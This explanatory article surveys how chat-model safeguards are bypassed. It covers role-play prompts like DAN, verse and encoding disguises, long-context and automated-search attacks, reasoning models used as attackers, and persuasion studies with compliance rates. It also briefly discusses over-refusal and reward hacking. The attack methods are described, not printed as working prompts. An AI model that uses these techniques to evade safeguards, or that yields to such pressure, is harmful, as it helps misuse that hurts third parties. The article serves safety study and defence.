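# Getting chat models past their safeguards: how filter bypasses and pressure on models are studied, and what the results mean for release

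## What a bypass is, and how a chat model is made to refuse

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer requests that people type in ordinary language. Their developers try to keep them from helping with some things, such as building weapons or breaking into computer networks. A safeguard is anything a developer uses for this purpose, such as the model's training, a separate program that blocks requests, staff who review suspicious use, or limits on who gets access. A bypass, more often called a jailbreak, is a way to get a model to produce an output that its safeguards should have prevented.

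Users have found bypasses ever since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers do not promise to end them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. We can therefore conclude little about a model just because a bypass exists. We also need to know which safeguard failed and what the user got out of it, which requires understanding how a chat model is made to refuse.

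### Two requests on their way through the safeguards

Suppose one person asks a chat model for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another, a programmer, asks the same model for help fixing a security flaw that a colleague has already found in their company's code. Anthropic has published a list of the uses it means to block or allow on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It classifies ransomware as prohibited use and the fix as benign use, so the right outcome is clear in both cases.

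Both requests draw on what the model learned in pre-training, when it picks up patterns from an enormous body of text. It learns how to attack software and how to fix it largely from the same material. Developers can remove dangerous material before training, but *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, explains that removing everything with a harmful use would ruin the model for legitimate work, and that harmful abilities can also arise from combinations of harmless material. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.) After pre-training alone, a model has no built-in tendency to refuse. It may help with the ransomware, but it may also fail to follow the programmer's instructions.

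Chat models learn to refuse during post-training, a second round of training in which developers shape how the model responds. Developers give the model example conversations to imitate, including some in which it declines a harmful request. They also ask people which of several answers they prefer and reward the model for giving the kind people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers have another AI system supply part of this feedback, based on a set of written principles. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that companies typically show a model thousands of requests it should not answer, and that the model learns from these to recognise others.

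The model now refuses a plainly worded request for ransomware. It may still answer if the request is reworded or split into steps, because this training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. The programmer runs the opposite risk, since a model can learn to decline whatever resembles an attack, and a repair job resembles one. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards, therefore gives every harmful prompt a harmless counterpart. Without the counterparts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

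The model also receives the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, along with the user's messages. In June 2026 a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator released what was allegedly the system prompt of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, it covered the model's personality and tone, its rules for refusing and what it should fall back on. The model processes the system prompt as it processes the user's messages, so the instructions hold only as far as training has taught the model to rank them above what the user writes. A user with a good enough story may still get the ransomware, and an instruction that is worded too broadly may keep the programmer from getting an answer. Keeping the system prompt secret adds little protection. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not consider their disclosure a security risk.

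A filter, or classifier, is a system separate from the chat model, often a smaller model, that reads requests, answers or both and blocks those it scores as harmful. It can stop the ransomware when the chat model's own training fails to. On Fable 5, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some filters fail when a user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts.

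The developer may have intended the filter to block the programmer's harmless request. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and a filter it added at the end of June flags ordinary coding and debugging even more often. A developer can adjust the margin later, and Anthropic has since changed its biology filter so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it.

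Later review picks up what the filters let through. Automated monitors look for patterns of misuse, and people read some of the conversations that the monitors flag. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it requires 30-day retention of customer data on Fable 5 for this purpose. Review can't take back ransomware that a user has already copied, but it can connect one odd request with the twenty before it. The Indian Express reported that this kind of monitoring showed Anthropic that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in trying to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The same article includes the experts' objection that the volume of use is vast and companies hesitate to shut out legitimate customers.

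As a last step, a developer can end a session, close an account or, in severe cases, go to the police. If the developer does this in error, the programmer loses the whole service instead of one answer. Researchers who probe models for weaknesses are especially at risk, since their conversations look like an attacker's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that enforcement can hinder useful safety research in this way. Limits on access can also help legitimate users. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and those partners can get help that the public version would block.

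Developers call this stacking of safeguards defence in depth. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," an Anthropic spokesperson told The Indian Express. That is true to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. A wording that gets past the model may well get past a filter that checks the same text, but a review of an account's history depends much less on how any one message is phrased.

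### Minor, narrow and universal bypasses

Definitions of a bypass differ on whether the output has to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues include harm in their glossary, which refers to prompts that make a system produce harmful content. Anthropic has been inconsistent. When Pliny the Liberator claimed in June 2026 to have got sensitive information out of Fable 5, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. But in its post of 30 June, the company counted as a "minor" jailbreak any trick that gets an answer from within the safety margin, where requests are very unlikely to do harm. By that looser definition, our programmer bypassed the safeguard by rephrasing a blocked question until Fable 5 answered it. The looser definition is better for judging safeguards, because a filter that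 fails on a harmless request has still failed, and any resulting harm can be measured separately.

A narrow bypass unblocks one specific behaviour. In the best-known and most disputed case, researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everybody until the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 at the end of the month. Anthropic protested that the finding was narrow and that other public models could do the same, and it later classed the bypass as minor. The company is not a neutral judge of this, but outsiders can check its claim about other models.

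Anthropic rates narrow harmful bypasses as typically low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do so little with each one. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited bypasses remain dangerous when they concern high-risk subjects. The two positions are closer than they look, because a narrow bypass restricts how many things an attacker can do but can still allow something very harmful.

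A universal bypass is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful outputs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with several leading developers, compares it to a recipe that a user can return to for accurate help throughout a long harmful process, whereas a one-off bypass might yield a single toxic remark. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's rating scale of November 2026 uses a different criterion. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the top score for scope goes to a bypass that works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.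 A technique could pass FAR.AI's threshold for chemistry and still be useless for hacking, so a developer's announcement that testers found no universal bypass means little unless readers know which domain was tested and what share of requests had to succeed.

### Problems that resemble a bypass

In a bypass, the person typing is trying to defeat the safeguards. In the form of prompt injection that now causes the most confusion, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model will read on a user's behalf, and the user is usually the victim. The terminology is unsettled even in official documents. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complains that a report from NIST, the US standards agency, files jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The developer must treat the user's own request with suspicion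 to stop a bypass, but must keep the model from obeying the document to stop planted instructions. Gray Swan, a safety startup, measures planted instructions separately in the tracker it launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that such instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. These figures don't measure how readily either model would help a user who wanted a weapon.

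Users can also remove a model's refusals by retraining it, if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the training to refuse. The user then doesn't need a clever prompt, and if the model runs on the user's own computer, no developer's filter or reviewer can block the request. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can never recall weights once they are public. Tests that prompt the released model show only how it behaves before such retraining.

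A model can also misbehave when nobody is trying to bypass its safeguards. This is called misalignment, a tendency to act against what people intend. One measurable form is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Gray Swan's tracker put the rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model with a low rate of reward hacking could still be easily bypassed by a user who lies to it.

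### Disguise and pressure

Pressure on a chat model means using persuasion, insistence, flattery, claimed authority or threats to make it give way. Researchers write of persuasion, social pressure and multi-turn attacks (attacks that run over several exchanges). People sometimes call this "model coercion", but "pressure" is a better word. The informal phrase is a little misleading because the user of a chat service has no force to apply, and even a threat is only more text.

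A user can disguise a harmful request with odd spelling, translation or a fictional setting, or can make it openly and pressure the model to comply. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by putting harmful requests into verse, which is a form of disguise. The security firm LayerX found an example of pressure in spring 2026, when Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. The request was open, but the model could not check the claim. Anthropic classes work of this sort as high-risk dual use, because the same action is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with whose permission. A filter that recognises the subject of a request is some use against pressure, since the subject is visible, but it cannot establish who the user is or what they have permission to do.

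Some attacks fit neither description neatly. In Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, a series of harmless-looking questions gradually leads the model to content that it would refuse if asked directly. This takes fewer than ten exchanges, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The user doesn't write in code or insist on anything, and conceals only where the conversation is going. The word "pressure" can also be ambiguous in reports of tests. When iAfrica writes that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, it may mean only that attackers tried many times.

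### From role-play prompts to a research subject

Most early bypasses disguised the request, often as a game. In late 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT users shared prompts that asked it to play a character free of its usual rules. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". When developers closed one loophole, users found another. These prompts were a serious problem because anyone could copy one and get around months of safety work, and it was unclear whether each patch had fixed the underlying weakness.

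Officials and researchers began to collect and sort the prompts. SecurityWeek quoted an AI security engineer who singled out a NIST report's use of DAN as a real-world example. NIST has kept revising its classification, and NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. FAR.AI now works from a list of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, which it combines automatically. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

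Bengio and colleagues report that many current models resist most of the older tricks, although new ones keep turning up. A prompt that works on the model may now also have to get past filters and, later, a reviewer. At the same time, models can do more. In 2023, a role-play prompt typically produced text for the user to read. Companies have since connected models to their customer records, internal documents and software tools, so a user who gets past the safeguards of such a system may be able to make it take actions as well as produce text.

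## The kinds of bypass and the weakness behind each

New bypasses keep appearing, but they exploit a small number of weaknesses, and a defender who knows the weakness can anticipate variants that nobody has published yet. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named two of these weaknesses, and researchers still build on its account. Both come from how developers train chat models.

### Competing aims and gaps in coverage

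Pre-training teaches a chat model to continue text plausibly, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals mostly agree, but a user can word a request so that refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text at an implausible point. Training has discouraged both, and sometimes this outweighs the model's training to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this weakness competing objectives. For example, someone who wants ransomware can call the request research or teaching material. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), such a label strengthens the model's tendency to help and so weakens its safety training by comparison.

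Wei and colleagues call the other weakness mismatched generalization. Safety training uses far fewer examples than pre-training, and most of them are in ordinary language, so the model can understand requests in many forms that it has never learned to refuse. If the ransomware request is written in one of those forms, the model may answer it.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas in spring 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety testing. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The researchers then tried 28 ways of changing the requests, and each model gave an on-topic answer to at least one version of every request. On 317 further requests, the three strongest methods together succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. These three were mostly combinations of simpler tricks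 that worked much less well alone.

The controls are more informative than these totals. One method gave GPT-4 rules for its answer that conflicted with refusing, and it succeeded on 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, keeping the prompt about as long and as odd, it succeeded on none, so the prompt's strangeness alone did not explain the result. Anthropic also seems to have trained Claude against harmful role-play, since every role-play prompt failed on it. But the training also led Claude to refuse a harmless request in the same role-plays, and other methods still worked.

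This evidence has two limits. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its accuracy, so their figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how harmful the answers were. They also could not inspect how either company had trained its model, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of failure as not well enough understood.

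### How refusal works inside the model

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. They compared models' predictions before and after safety training at each position of a harmful answer. The difference was large at the start and small afterwards.

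A further experiment showed how much a model's safety depends on how its answer begins. Before any safety training, a small model in Meta's Llama 2 family gave harmful answers to 69% of the test requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to 2% with the most effective wording. When they instead supplied the first part of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time, up from almost never.

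Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers for a model don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop. In the later rounds of training, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice recovering from one. This also explains why retraining removes refusals so easily. Six steps of retraining on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%.

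Developers can at least partly correct this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it resisted several kinds of attack better. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different training method suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly, in total, as a standard one on all three models tested, and the gain lasted well beyond the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. A safeguard that checks partway through an answer could use these signs.

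Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied the internal activity of 13 open models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern of change across those numbers. In each model, they found one direction that separated harmful requests from harmless ones and also controlled refusal. When they erased it, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused even harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. This method requires access to the model's weights, so nobody can use it through a chat window. But the finding helps explain why such different tricks succeed, because each may only need to weaken the same narrow signal.

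*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later corrections to the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, so a bypass may get a model to answer a request it still recognises as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but strengthening or weakening any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Refusal is therefore less simple than Arditi and colleagues' title claims, though it still seems to depend on fairly few internal controls. Zhao and colleagues' result is more useful to a defender, because a monitor that reads the model's internal recognition of harm might catch a bypass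 that has got past its refusal.

### Changed framing or style

A user can put a harmful request into a story, a scholarly exercise or an unusual literary style. This can exploit both weaknesses at once, because the style may be unlike anything in the safety training and the exercise gives the model a legitimate-looking task to complete.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti et al., 2025), an Italian study, is the best-known test of whether a request's style can get it past a model's safeguards. The latest version, from January 2026, covers 25 models. The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, each containing a harmful request, and got unsafe answers 62% of the time. They also had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse. These requests got unsafe answers 8% of the time in prose and 43% in verse.

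The second result is stronger evidence because it covers far more poems, each with a prose counterpart. With only 20 hand-written poems, one answer changes a model's score by five percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5 (10%) and its smallest version (0%) is two poems. The researchers suggest that smaller models may resist better because they cannot work out the request in a poem, but say this needs further checking.

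The averages also hide large differences between developers. On the 1,200 converted requests, the rate for DeepSeek's models rose from 10% to 72%, while OpenAI's rose from 2% to 9% and Anthropic's from 2% to 5%. One Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was slightly safer with verse than with prose. So the word "universal" in the title is an overstatement. Only two of the 25 models exceeded FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, even across all the converted requests. The variation suggests that a developer's choices in training can remove most of the effect.

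The study tested models at their developers' default settings, with one prompt at a time, and did not examine separate filters. Three other models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The researchers say their success rates are probably a lower bound because they graded conservatively, but they acknowledge that model judges tend to overcount unsafe answers. The difference between the success rates for prose and verse is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

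The follow-up shows that styles other than verse can also bypass safeguards. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (April 2026) rewrote requests from the same standard test in five other literary and scholarly styles and gave them to 31 models. The original requests succeeded 4% of the time and the rewritten ones 55%. Success rates for the five styles ranged from 37% to 65%. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate for rewritten requests, at 17%, but that was still 14 points higher than for the originals. Some of the highest rates were for subjects such as election advice and defamation, so the 55% doesn't measure how often models gave catastrophic help. But requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm still got an unsafe answer in 57% of cases.

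A low success rate on plainly worded requests may therefore show only that a model recognises familiar wording. To test this, a defender needs to keep the harmful aim fixed, vary the style and compare the success rates. Adding a few poems to the safety training would not be enough, because attackers can choose another style.

### Changed language or form

A user can also translate a request into another language or write it in a form that people rarely use in conversation. These bypasses work mainly because of the gap in coverage, since the model can interpret the request but was trained on few examples of refusing one like it.

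Wei and colleagues rewrote their 32 harmful requests in a common computer encoding. GPT-4 then answered 34% of them, up from 3% in plain English, and Claude v1.3 answered 38%, up from none. OpenAI's older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but it generally could not read the encoding and 91% of its replies were unclear, so the low figure does not mean it was safer. GPT-4's ability to read the encoding made it vulnerable to this bypass. Developers have long since replaced these models, but models have kept gaining abilities, and each new ability may open a gap that earlier testing had no reason to look for.

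A filter smaller than the model it protects may miss a harmful request because it cannot interpret it. Checking the answer instead may not help if the answer is in the same unusual form as the request. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need safety-capability parity, meaning safeguards about as sophisticated as the model they protect. A developer might partly avoid this demanding requirement by blocking forms that few legitimate users need, though blocking a human language would be much harder to justify than blocking an obscure code.

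### Very long context

A model's context is all the text it takes into account when it answers, including the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Developers have increased how much text the context can hold, which allows prompts much longer than most examples in safety training. Galisai and colleagues describe attacks that hide a harmful request in a long, intricate problem, and suggest that these attacks probably work because post-training includes too few long examples.

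Anil and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that contain many examples of harmful answers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate of these prompts followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples multiplied it by a roughly constant factor. The rate cannot keep rising this way forever, but where the pattern holds, a test with short prompts will miss most of the danger.

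Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have a related weakness. Researchers had expected these steps to make refusals more reliable, but in November Fortune (2025) reported on an attack that hides harmful requests among them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests, including on major commercial models. Panfilov and colleagues cite other research in which more reasoning by the model lowered attackers' success, so reasoning may still help against ordinary attacks.

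Defenders can test a model with prompts of the maximum length the product accepts. If the safeguards hold only for short prompts, the developer can limit prompt length until the safeguards improve, although this will make the product less useful for people with long documents.

### Automated search

An attacker can also have a program try many variations of a prompt and keep those that bring the model closer to answering. The results often look like gibberish. Qi and colleagues explain that they work because refusal depends heavily on an answer's first words. The program only has to make a compliant opening more likely, and the model will tend to continue from there. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that such strings suppress the signal for refusal inside a model.

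In a comparison that Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024, using a standard set of 159 harmful requests, a search tailored to each request succeeded 35% of the time against a small Llama 2 model and 80% of the time against a model of the same size in Alibaba's Qwen family. Without any attack, the rates were 0% and 7%. Both models are now several generations old, so the rates are less instructive than the gap between them, which shows that two models that refuse nearly all harmful requests in ordinary use can differ greatly once somebody searches for a weakness.

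The most effective searches need access to a model's workings, which hosted services don't give. But a prompt found on an open model may also work on a closed one. According to *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey from October 2025, the best-known search method produces prompts that carry over particularly well to models whose workings the attacker can't see. So a developer can't rely on secrecy alone, and blocking one string does little because a program can generate more. Even a crude search can succeed. Qi and colleagues point out that repeatedly sampling answers to the same request, with varied settings, will sometimes produce one that doesn't begin with a refusal. A defender who tests each request only once therefore learns little about what a user could get in hundreds of tries.

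### Other models as attackers

A language model can also carry out the attack, writing a message, reading the reply and adjusting its next message as a person would. It mostly exploits the weaknesses already described, so the main change is that an attack requires less human labour and skill.

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Nature Communications, February 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver instructed four reasoning models to get harmful answers out of nine widely used chat models in ten-turn conversations. Every attacker tried 70 harmful requests on every target. Three models scored the answers from 0 to 5, with a 5 meant only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

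The study's headline success rate of 97% means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a top-scoring answer from at least one target. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded or the failure rate of any one model. The results for each target are more useful. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to 3% of the requests, counted across all four attackers, compared with 61% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B on only 13%, largely because the Qwen model kept revealing its plans to the target.

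Two control experiments support the claim that the bypasses depended on using reasoning models as attackers. When the researchers put the requests directly to the targets, even the weakest target gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a smaller set of requests, only four of 900 answers got the top score. The reasoning attackers relied mostly on persuasion and gradual escalation. They wrote ordinary prose, so a filter that flags gibberish would not have caught them.

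Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that bypassing safeguards has become cheap and accessible to non-experts, but their results give some reason for caution. The researchers refined the attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and the attacks did not appear to succeed when the attackers received only a brief order. Some expertise was therefore still necessary, although one person could write good instructions for many others to copy. The researchers did not publish theirs. They also could not check the accuracy of all the harmful answers.

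Some researchers describe a troubling pattern they call alignment regression, in which each more capable generation of models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of others. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers but also harder targets. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, allowed up to 25 attempts at each request, and compared the results with the models' scores on a general exam of knowledge and reasoning. Success depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target, and it fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. They therefore expect human testers to become less effective against future models, and models already in use to become easier to attack as better attackers appear.

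General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model attacks or resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Specialised training can also help an attacker. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since extended to cover 2026, describes small models that were trained specifically to find bypasses and succeed against much larger models. Safeguards that were good enough at release may not be a year later, even if the model is unchanged. Developers should repeat their tests whenever a much stronger attacker becomes available, and test new models for how well they attack as well as how well they resist.

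### Whether any model can be fully resistant

Wei and colleagues made an argument in 2023 that supports Anthropic's view that full resistance is probably impossible. As long as developers train a model to be helpful and to stay close to what it learned in pre-training, while also training it to refuse, the first two aims will outweigh refusal on some requests. A larger model does not solve this, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. A larger model also gains new abilities, which can combine in more ways than safety training can cover, and an attacker needs only one combination that the developer missed.

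This is an inference from how developers train models and how those models have failed, not a mathematical proof, and it depends on three assumptions. First, the harmful ability has to remain in the model after safety training. If a developer kept that knowledge out altogether, no wording could bring it back, though we saw earlier why this is difficult. Second, developers have to continue adding safety after pre-training. Wei and colleagues say that fully resolving the conflict may require building human values in from the beginning, so their conclusion is about current methods and not every possible model. Third, the attacker must be free to keep trying, which is less realistic if a developer closes accounts after repeated attempts.

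The evidence since 2023 partly supports the argument. Attackers have kept finding bypasses in every generation of models, as it predicts, but some of the weaknesses have proved less permanent than they looked. Developers can extend refusal beyond an answer's first words, and the verse study found that some developers had almost eliminated an effect that was very large in other developers' models. Any current model probably has some bypass, but it may not be easy to find.

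The usual reply, based on that distinction, is that a safeguard only has to make a bypass take more effort than it is worth. The ransomware buyer who needs three weeks of expert work to get past a chat model will probably buy the software from another criminal instead. On this view, a bypass doesn't matter if almost nobody who would misuse it has the time and skill to find it. The difference between 3% and 90% under the same attacks in Hagendorff and colleagues' study suggests that developers have considerable control over how much effort a bypass takes.

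Whether making bypasses harder to find is enough depends on who has to find them and how often. If each attacker must discover a new bypass for each request, the effort can deter many people. But if one expert publishes a universal bypass, everyone else can use it with little effort until the developer responds. Automated attackers reduce the effort further. Panfilov and colleagues cite research by Howe and colleagues (2025) on training models against attacks, which found that additional computing power helped the attacker more than the defender. The value of the output also matters, because a well-funded group that wants a biological weapon could find even a very difficult bypass worth the effort, while an ordinary criminal may give up.

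## Persuasion, insistence and threats

A user can also state a harmful request openly and try to persuade the model to answer it. This takes no knowledge of encodings or search programs, so where it works, almost anyone can do it. Researchers who study this kind of pressure measure whether the model refuses less often, answers less accurately, or gives up a correct answer because the user objects. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but only the first is a bypass, and results for one are weak evidence about the other two.

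### Persuading a model to refuse less

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields and sorted them into 13 strategies. Most are things people do every day, such as citing evidence or giving a compliment, but the list also includes threats and lies. The researchers trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests with each technique and sent 33,600 rewritten requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had blocked all 42 originals. Logical argument and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories of harm, while threats did comparatively badly.

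The study is better known for its second experiment, in which the attacks succeeded on at least 92% of requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model. In each round, the researchers tried 40 techniques in turn until one worked, and they allowed up to ten rounds, or 400 messages, per request. Within three rounds, they succeeded on 88% of requests with GPT-4 and on none with two early Claude models. They suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain the difference, though the two companies' models differed in many other ways.

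Zeng and colleagues compared their rewritten requests with the plain originals. A rewritten request is longer and often softer in tone, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from persuasion. Researchers have since regrouped the techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), for example, gives coercion its own class and calls it the most overtly adversarial form of persuasion, though going by the 2024 results, it is not the most effective.

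A team based at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School wrote prompts in pairs to make them comparable. One prompt in each pair used one of seven principles of persuasion, and the other matched it in length, tone and context but left the principle out. The team included Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, and the psychologists Angela Duckworth and Robert Cialdini. The principles come from Cialdini's work on how people influence one another.

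Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tried these pairs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied 33% of the time without persuasion and 72% of the time with it.

For lidocaine, compliance with the seven supposedly neutral control prompts ranged from under 1% to almost 100%, so incidental differences in wording could matter as much as any principle of persuasion. These differences also limited what the experiment could detect, since praise can barely raise a compliance rate already at 99.9%. When the researchers added more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion increased compliance only about half the time, because in the rest of the cases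 the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused, whatever the wording.

In a later, more careful study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models with reasoning switched on: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opiate and a sedative. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

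| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Help the model has already given | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | An expert's standing | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |

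Commitment, unity and social proof account for about 70% of the total increase. The researchers warn against treating this as a ranking, because each result depends on how they put the principle into words. The averages also hide some very large effects. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6% of the time when it came from a stranger in an imagined scene and 66% of the time when it came from a sister. (The magazine also writes that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance. On the pooled figures, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9 and the probability by a little under half.)

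The 51% includes partial answers, in which the model named the chemicals but left out quantities or temperatures. The researchers also chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. For both reasons, the figure doesn't show how often these models hand out drug recipes in general. Choosing such substances is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it leaves open whether persuasion would work on a request that a model always refuses, such as one for a biological weapon. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed well but not perfectly with those of two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73). The judge's errors would probably affect both halves of each pair, so the increase is more reliable than either rate.

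The effect of persuasion fell from 39 points in the first study to 16 in the newer one, but the newer study used different substances and a different scale, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers think models have become harder to persuade, and point out that the newer models reason before they answer. They also attribute the smaller effect partly to the easier request in the first study, which was for an insult. The choice of request explains little, however, because persuasion raised compliance in that study by 38 points for lidocaine and 39 for insults.

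Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance plummets when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic. In some conversations, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it. The researchers therefore had to make their time pressure less obvious. Their 16 points measure the effect of persuasion that skilled people had adjusted to these models, and a clumsy user might achieve less or even make a refusal more likely.

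### Threats, rewards and accuracy

In 2025 the Wharton group tested the popular advice that threatening a chat model or promising it a tip improves its performance. Neither had a significant overall effect on difficult exam questions, although models did noticeably better or worse on some individual questions. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and offered money for each correct answer in some of the prompts. The offers also had no detectable effect. The models had plenty of room to improve, since they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles without an offer. With 20 attempts per model on each task, the experiment could have missed a small effect in a single model, but is unlikely to have missed a large one across all of them.

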